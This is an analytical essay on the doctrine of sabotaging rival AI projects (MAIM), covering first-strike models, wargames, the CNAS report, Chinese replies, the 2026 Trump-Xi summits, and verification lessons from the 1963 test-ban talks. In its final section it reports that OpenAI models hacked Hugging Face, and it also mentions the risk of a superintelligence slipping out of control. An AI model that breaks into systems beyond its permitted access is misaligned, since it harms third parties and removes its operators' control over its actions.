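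China could retaliate. If attacking a Chinese datacenter by mistake might lead to nuclear war, *F* is enormous as well, and a careful leader would want strong evidence before attacking. Much of the disagreement about MAIM is about whether a government would fear its rival's superintelligence more than nuclear war.

### Striking in case the rival strikes

Arnold also describes a spiral in which each government expects its rival to attack if the rival thinks that government is close to superintelligence. Each concludes that it should attack first, and knows that the other is reasoning the same way. Schelling analyzed this problem for nuclear weapons and called it the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

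The logic of striking first is weaker for AI than for missiles. A nuclear first strike might destroy the missiles that would otherwise hit the attacker, but wrecking a rival's datacenter leaves its hackers and bombers untouched. Striking first can only ensure that the rival's project is damaged too. A government could also do that by retaliating later, but it might not notice covert sabotage for months, and by then its own hidden access to the rival's network might be gone.

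A simple model shows how far such fears could spread. Suppose a government loses *L* if it alone is sabotaged, and loses *C* by sabotaging its rival, mainly through the risk of escalation. It will sabotage its rival if it thinks the chance of being sabotaged is above *C/L*. Suppose too that governments' thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, that no government knows its rival's threshold, and that everyone believes 5% of governments would sabotage their rival no matter what.

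Any government with a threshold below 5% will then strike as a precaution. This raises the chance that a rival strikes to almost 10%, so governments with slightly higher thresholds strike too. By the 14th step more than half of all governments would strike, and if the reasoning continues, all of them would. But if no government would strike for a risk below 10%, the process stops at once and the chance stays at 5%.

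Real leaders don't think 14 steps ahead, and they can talk to each other. The model still suggests that a few reckless governments can do a lot of damage if others are nervous enough to act on small risks, but very little otherwise.

Other theorists doubt that sabotage requires fear. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but whatever one state does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both sabotage. If Root is right, reassurance will not help much, because a government that trusted its rival completely would still gain from sabotage. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each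 state. Such models are only as reliable as the payoffs they assume, and nobody knows what the payoffs of superintelligence would be.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and a faster, less cautious one. Exactly one of them develops AGI. If developing it first is worth more than the added risk, both tend to speed up. If the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but an agreement to hold back becomes more stable. The model assumes both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, so neither can misread the other.

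### What players did in the games

In role-playing games, players can misunderstand each other. One of the best documented is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the race to build AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues collected the impressions of people who had run 43 sessions over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the game typically has four teams, which play technology companies and governments such as China and the United States.

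The company teams usually raced each other. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally, so a government team that believed them would have misjudged the danger. Government teams that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". The game's developers told Axios that this concern had been growing.

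TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in Paris, set in 2026, whose 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to hold back its AI, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The export ban looked like an economic measure, well short of sabotage, but it still brought the two countries to the edge of war.

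David Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, reported a calmer pattern in two games, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The group behind the AI 2027 scenario made the game of that name, in which players act as governments, AI companies and AI systems. In both games, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed both projects, but both continued, and Abecassis called the result stable. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

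This counts against MAIM, which depends on the threat of stopping a project. It also counts against Arnold's argument, because sabotage became routine without setting off the spiral he fears. If both sides slow down equally, the leader also keeps its lead. A follower that needed six months to reach the leader's present level would need a year at half speed.

But these games are very weak evidence. Abecassis himself called his sample limited. The people who design and run a game largely decide how much damage sabotage does, so if they believe a laboratory can restore a training run from its last backup, sabotage in the game will only cause delays. Players know that nobody will die. They also came to play a game about dangerous AI, so they take superintelligence seriously from the start, which a real cabinet might not.

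Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, valued the games because people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. By that standard the games have been useful. The American players in Paris learned that a trade restriction could raise the risk of war, and Swaine's simulation produced a real misunderstanding.

### Slow and unclear, or fast and open

Planners might reduce these risks by getting through the dangerous period quickly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains conflicting views on whether this would work.

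Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend or where they draw their red lines. She starts from the security dilemma, as described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which one state takes steps to protect itself and others assume the worst because they can't tell whether those steps are defensive. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

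She concludes that fast, open development might be safer than slow, secret development. Governments could follow each other's progress through published test results and computing power figures. AGI could also help keep the peace by forecasting how a rival would interpret a move or how sanctions would backfire economically.

Her Cold War example supports only part of this. In the late 1950s American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, they had used satellite photographs to estimate that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. This relieved Washington, but many historians think it was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year, since the Americans now knew how weak he was. A Chinese government that learned exactly how far behind it was might be similarly alarmed.

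Kreps also makes two assumptions that now look doubtful. She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which seems very long after the progress of 2026. She also assumes enough openness for governments and leading companies to follow one another's progress, though she acknowledges that a state might gain from secrecy while its rival was open. But Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos to search for software flaws for weeks before foreign governments heard of it, so even a relatively open company does not reveal its best work immediately.

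Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the problem. He argues that competition makes companies cut corners, such as by allowing less time for outside testing. They used to hold back some models for many months, but by 2025 their own reports described outside testing that lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear forces might then feel compelled to strike first.

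James Fearon, another political scientist, thinks that last fear is exaggerated. He argues that even a state with very advanced AI could not be sure of destroying a well-run nuclear arsenal in one strike, because it could not test the attack realistically and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, a missed warning would be much less disastrous than MAIM's advocates think, and a leader would have little reason to act on a doubtful alarm. Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government that thought its arsenal was about to become useless might attack even if the arsenal was safe.

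### Does the danger come from the proposal?

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised the problem of premature attack in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a response to the MAIM paper published about a week after it. Their argument, which Mazarr later restated, is that a government would have no clear threshold for attacking, and its intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify a war. It would also have a reason to hurry, because a rival that reached superintelligence first could probably block any attack. Each side would therefore examine the other's AI work with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The three also doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

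Hendrycks and Khoja reply to both Arnold and Rehman and his colleagues that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, which would go on without MAIM. They think rational states could not avoid escalation without some form of cooperation. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders or stealing their models. In their view, MAIM gives such states milder options, along with talks and verification.

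The temptation to attack a rival's project doesn't depend on a doctrine. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear sites without ever announcing a red line. But under a doctrine, officials have to write attack plans, hackers have to find a way into the rival's datacenters before a crisis, and analysts have to look for crossings of the red line, as the RYAN officers looked for lit windows. An announced line also makes it embarrassing to do nothing after an alarm.

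Whether MAIM would make things better or worse therefore depends on what governments already expect and do. Mazarr thinks that neither Washington nor Beijing currently expects a sudden, decisive defeat in AI, and that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If so, a public threat of sabotage could create a fear that hardly exists now. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI or prepare to disrupt it, since that is already their job. If they are right, the threat would mostly make existing plans public.

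Slowing a training run does much less harm than bombing a datacenter, so doing it by mistake does less harm too. But by the formula above, a smaller *F* lowers the amount of evidence a leader needs. A government with milder forms of sabotage available would probably use them more often, and on weaker evidence, than one whose only option was an airstrike. The reduced harm from each mistake is worth the additional attacks if small attacks don't escalate.

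Verification is the strongest part of the reply. Inspectors who could confirm that a datacenter was only serving customers might cut the share of harmless projects that set off alarms from 10% to 1%, and that change alone raised the share of alarms that were real from 32% to 83%. But the threat of sabotage is supposed to get a rival to accept those inspections, so the threat would be in force before any inspectors arrived.

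### Lowering the stakes

Karl Mueller groups the ways of preventing an attack on an AI project into three kinds. A state can make the attack less likely to succeed by hardening, hiding or duplicating its facilities. It can threaten to retaliate, which works poorly against a saboteur it can't identify. And it can make peace more attractive through openness or shared technology.

Mazarr combines protection and reassurance in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and might work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and would improve its intelligence on foreign projects. Most important, it would prepare its whole society to withstand AI-enabled attacks, with stronger cybersecurity,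 better-protected infrastructure and practice at working through disruptions. He argues that the Cold War did not become a direct war because each side could have struck back after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first.

In the model of mutual fear, resilience reduces *L*, the loss a side suffers if it alone is sabotaged. Suppose that *L* is 100 and *C* is 5, so a government strikes if it sees more than a 5% chance of being struck. If backup sites and spare chips cut *L* to 25, that threshold rises to 20%. The promise not to attack lowers each side's estimate of the risk, though promises are easy to make and a government planning a surprise attack would make one too.

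Mazarr suggests that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI to protect it from attack, but this works against his other measures. It would make the AI harder to sabotage but also harder to understand, so Chinese analysts would have more reason to suspect the worst. Backup capacity that both sides know about would give much of the protection without the secrecy.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who argue for MAIM, would also object to the hardening. They want states to avoid protecting their AI in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because the rival might take it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Both sides have a point, and the risk depends partly on timing. Once a project is well protected, nobody gains much by attacking it. While the protection is still being built, a nervous rival may think it is about to lose its last chance to attack, as Israel did before Iraq's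 reactor started running. Gradual, publicly explained measures would be less alarming than a sudden move underground.

Mazarr bases his plan on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no country can suddenly dominate. He concedes that a single sharp threshold could change this. Frelinger and Mueller, whose AGI Rideout strategy RAND published in April 2026, want the United States to be ready whichever course AI takes. They would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible afterwards, whereas most proposals in this debate aim to win the race or slow it down.

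Rideout is attractive because a government can begin it today without proving anything about its rival, such as whether a datacenter in Inner Mongolia is training a dangerous model. If its analysts are wrong, the country can still use the better cybersecurity and spare capacity it paid for. Resilience could help a country survive a rival's superweapons, if Fearon is right about their limits. It offers much less protection if the rival loses control of a superintelligence, the danger that led Yudkowsky to propose airstrikes.

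## Washington and Beijing in 2026

As of early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly threatened to use force against the other's AI projects, though either may have done so privately. Hu Xijin, former editor of the Chinese state tabloid Global Times, wrote in *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centers, Hit Back at Its Homeland* (2026) that officials on both sides avoid talking publicly about an all-out showdown.

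Washington publishes precise rules about Chinese AI, but they concern trade. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has specified how powerful a chip can be before an American company needs a license to sell it to China. A company that breaks the rules risks fines and prosecution.

### What CNAS recommended

The most discussed advice to Washington in 2026 came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank whose staff often move in and out of government. CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* on August 27. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and asks how it would change the competition between the United States and China.

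Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically make its owner dominant. A government would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence more cheaply than it could get them by other means, and it might fail. He also doubts that China is racing toward AGI the way Silicon Valley is. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of AI priorities, but he thinks it may never become the main goal.

Three of his recommendations bear directly on red lines. He argues that the United States should develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that frontier models reach. It should also hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and open diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

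The tracking and the exercise would help American officials choose a trigger for an attack, but the trigger could not deter Beijing, which would not know what it was. The exercise would still be useful if the organizers released the evidence in stages, as an intelligence service would receive it, and recorded when each player wanted to act. They could then repeat it with the same early evidence but a harmless Chinese project. If the players attacked both times, Washington would learn that its trigger didn't work.

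Stokes also advises preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. That advice makes sense only if the United States could still catch up afterwards, which MAIM's advocates doubt. If Stokes is right that a country needs time to turn AGI into power, its rivals have less reason to attack early.

Other advisers would avoid the question of when to attack. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence, because American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Frelinger and Mueller recommend preparing to survive a rival's breakthrough. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose negotiated limits.

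### AGI as a trigger

Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss the term AGI as vacuous, although it is the obvious name for a red line because companies say they are building AGI and the public has heard of it. The CNAS report helps explain their objection.

Stokes divides the coming years into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. A state that wanted to prevent its rival's AGI would have to act by the second phase. But Stokes warns that the phases may blur together if AGI's arrival is "neither discrete nor observable".

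If AGI arrives on a particular day inside a closed laboratory, an inspector could find out, but if it arrives gradually, even full access would not settle the matter. Suppose a company tests its models on 1,000 kinds of office work, and they match people on 600 in January, 700 in April and 800 in July. The definition of AGI doesn't specify how many tasks are enough, so one government could say that the company had AGI in January, and another could look at the same results in July and say that it still didn't.

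Even business partners have struggled with how to determine whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once gave the companies different rights after that point, and in October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Washington and Beijing have no such panel, and if they did, they would have far more reason to dispute its verdict.

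### From a report to a headline

The summary of the CNAS report recommends an exercise about intervention but leaves the methods open and does not mention bombing. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, the body of the report describes how a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI with infiltrators or cyberattacks, and suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. It also notes that conventional weapons could destroy datacenters. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes Stokes calling such an attack the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

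At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese datacenters. He compared this to the early nuclear age, when officials had to learn the science before they could work out policy. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that striking datacenters over what they might do in the future would be "the height of recklessness".

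Headlines then presented an option as a recommendation. The headline of Collins (2026) began with *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. An automatically written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents had a similar title, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), although it noted that no incident had occurred.

American models are some months ahead, so for now China is the laggard state. Under the report's wording, any argument that justifies Washington sabotaging a Chinese breakthrough also justifies Beijing sabotaging an American one, and Beijing would probably face the decision first. The coverage mostly overlooked this.

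### Replies from China

Chinese commentators responded within days. In an article reposted in Huaqiao Wang's *"Utterly Reckless"* (2026), Guancha, a nationalist news site in Shanghai, acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a government decision but said that openly discussing strikes poisons the atmosphere. The article also said that China wants humans to keep control of military AI and that technological competition is no reason for war. WinFuture's German report *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy Proposal", 2026) says that Chinese state media equated the idea with terrorism.

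Hu responded that China should treat an American strike on a datacenter as a declaration of war and attack American bases and datacenters in the Asia-Pacific region, then targets in the United States. He suggests firing an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, which he says would cost no more than a few hundred million yuan. American radar operators could not tell what kind of warhead the missile carried while it was in flight, so they might well mistake it for a nuclear one.

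Hu holds no office, but he has in effect drafted a red line, and it is much clearer than any of the proposed lines about AI. Everyone would know if a missile had hit a datacenter in China, and no American president could cross the line by accident. But the line doesn't cover cyberattacks or covert interference, which Stokes thinks are less likely to bring retaliation. If American officials believed both men, they would rule out bombing and conclude that these other methods were fairly safe.

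Hu also wants China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, and uses Stokes's remarks as an argument for building more. Robert Johnson warned in 1964 that an American threat against China's nuclear sites would give Beijing a justification for its bomb.

He urged Chinese think tanks to publish a direct answer to CNAS, which suggests he did not know of one. A Chinese plan for sabotaging American AI may exist, but the published reaction focuses on how China should respond to an attack. Chinese academic writing on the subject is more hopeful. Fudan University (2026) describes the long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States on AI as promising.

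In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though not over AI development. Iran was at war with the United States, the Emirates and Bahrain both host American forces, and Amazon is an American company. That is enough to explain the choice of target, and Iran had announced no limit on anyone's AI. The strikes suggest that Hu's threat against American datacenters in Asia is realistic, but they reveal little about how a nuclear power would react to losing a datacenter in peacetime.

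### Three summits

Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026. In May, on the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Trump said afterwards that they had talked about guardrails. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first round would take place before Xi's visit to Washington. The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in 2024.

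Chinese state media and commentators saw the American interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Asia Times reports their view that Washington feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. A Chinese official who believed this would probably suspect that any limit the Americans proposed was meant to hold China back.

At the White House on September 24, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Reports differ on what they agreed. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a new AI safety channel. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) describes only a decision to continue their AI dialogue and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. It also quotes the US trade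 representative, Jamieson Greer, saying there were "no specific new AI developments".

The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This change makes a red line harder to word. In the MAIM debate, superintelligence means a kind of AI that nobody has built. If the word now also covers the models that companies sell today, a threat to stop a rival's superintelligence could apply to almost any AI project.

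The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) the same day.

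The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described one of the guardrails on television, saying that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

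The agreement limits how armies use AI, so either country could honor it while building a superintelligence. Compliance would also be very hard to check. In 1998 Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed to stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other's countries, though neither could verify the change and either could reverse it within minutes. Such promises can improve relations, but a government could not use a breach as a trigger for sabotage because it would probably never detect one.

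### Which comes first, the threat or the inspectors?

If Washington and Beijing agreed on a red line, they would need a way to check whether either had crossed it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes MAIM, predicts that the threat of sabotage will win inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because the threat isn't credible until inspectors can detect a crossing.

A little algebra makes the objection more precise. Suppose a rival would gain G by crossing the line and lose S if someone sabotaged its project. Let q be the chance of sabotage if it crosses and r the chance if it complies. Crossing is worth G − qS and complying is worth −rS, so the threat deters the rival only if

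(q − r) × S > G

A threat works only to the extent that complying makes the rival safer. If the threatening state is guessing whether the rival has crossed the line, the rival is about as likely to be punished either way, so even a devastating threat gives it little reason to comply.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, reply in effect that governments are not simply guessing, since they have spies and satellites. A state can therefore begin with a loosely worded threat, use it to win some openness, and then draw more exact lines. They also propose having AI systems inspect a project's code on site and report only whether it meets the agreed limits. That would make openness less risky for a laboratory with secrets, provided both governments trusted the inspecting system.

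Suppose S is 100, and espionage alone gives a q of 50% and an r of 30%. The threat then deters any crossing worth less than 20. That would not stop a country that expected a superintelligence to be worth several times as much, but it might get visitors into a few datacenters if refusing them is worth less than 20. If the visits then raised q to 90% and lowered r to 5%, the same threat would deter a crossing worth up to 85. So the process can start without inspectors, as long as the first demand is small.

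A demand for access is also easier to verify than a ban on dangerous AI research, because everyone can see whether the rival has granted it.

Iraq is the best test of whether threats lead a state to accept inspections. In the autumn of 2002, under threat of invasion, Saddam Hussein readmitted weapons inspectors after almost four years, as MAIM would predict. The inspectors found no nuclear program, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway. A government that remembers this may refuse inspections because it doubts that a clean result would protect it.

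China and the United States are also much harder to threaten than Iraq was. Each could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Each would also want to inspect the other, so Chinese inspectors would have to visit SpaceX and Anthropic.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on inspections without threatening each other, but failed because they could not settle how many to allow. They had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, together with Britain, since 1958. Aircraft could detect tests in the open air by collecting their debris, but underground tests were harder to detect because the instruments of the time could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted to send teams to examine some of the suspicious tremors, and at first asked for about 20 visits a year. Soviet leaders thought the visits would be a cover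 for spying.

In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He expected this to settle the matter, writing that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had said eight to ten. The Americans came down to seven in February 1963, and the Soviets stayed at three. Khrushchev complained to a visiting American editor, Norman Cousins, that he had persuaded his own government to accept three and now looked foolish.

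The negotiators were arguing over a number whose value they had not established. The American side wanted to discuss what an inspection would involve, such as how large an area a team could search, but the Soviet side wanted to settle the number first. The table gives illustrative figures for how much the number might have mattered if 60 tremors a year looked suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random. The last column applies the same method to AI, for a case in which one of 40 large datacenters secretly carries out a banned 39-day training run that leaves no trace, and inspectors visit random sites on random days.

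| Inspections per year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five secret tests | Chance of catching the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% | 5% |

Seven inspections instead of three would have roughly doubled the chance of catching a cheat, but even seven would not have guaranteed it. Good seismic evidence about which tremors to examine could have helped more than extra inspections.

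Occasional visits work much worse for AI than for nuclear tests. An underground explosion leaves radioactive debris that a team can drill for weeks later, whereas a company can move a finished model to another site and delete its records. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes a similar contrast with uranium enrichment, which leaves radiological signatures. AGI needs only computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world have. Negotiators who haggled over the number of visits to datacenters would repeat the mistake of 1963. They would do better to discuss permanent monitoring devices and records that a company can't alter.

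The test-ban talks succeeded once the two sides stopped trying to ban tests they couldn't detect. In July 1963, on the same trip to Moscow where he raised the subject of China's bomb, Harriman helped negotiate a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors, because each side could detect violations from its own territory or from international waters and airspace. It left underground tests legal, and both countries carried out hundreds more of them. China refused to sign and tested its first bomb in the atmosphere 14 months later.

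A similar bargain on AI would limit only what satellites can see, so it would cover very large datacenters but not small clusters or better algorithms. Washington and Beijing could verify compliance without resolving the circularity problem. But companies would have a reason to move their work into whatever the agreement left out, as the testers did.

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing has a precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, while they were still deadlocked over inspections. If the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. A channel would let Washington explain, but the two sides would first have to settle what counts as an incident, how soon to report it and who answers. In February 2023, after an American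 fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.
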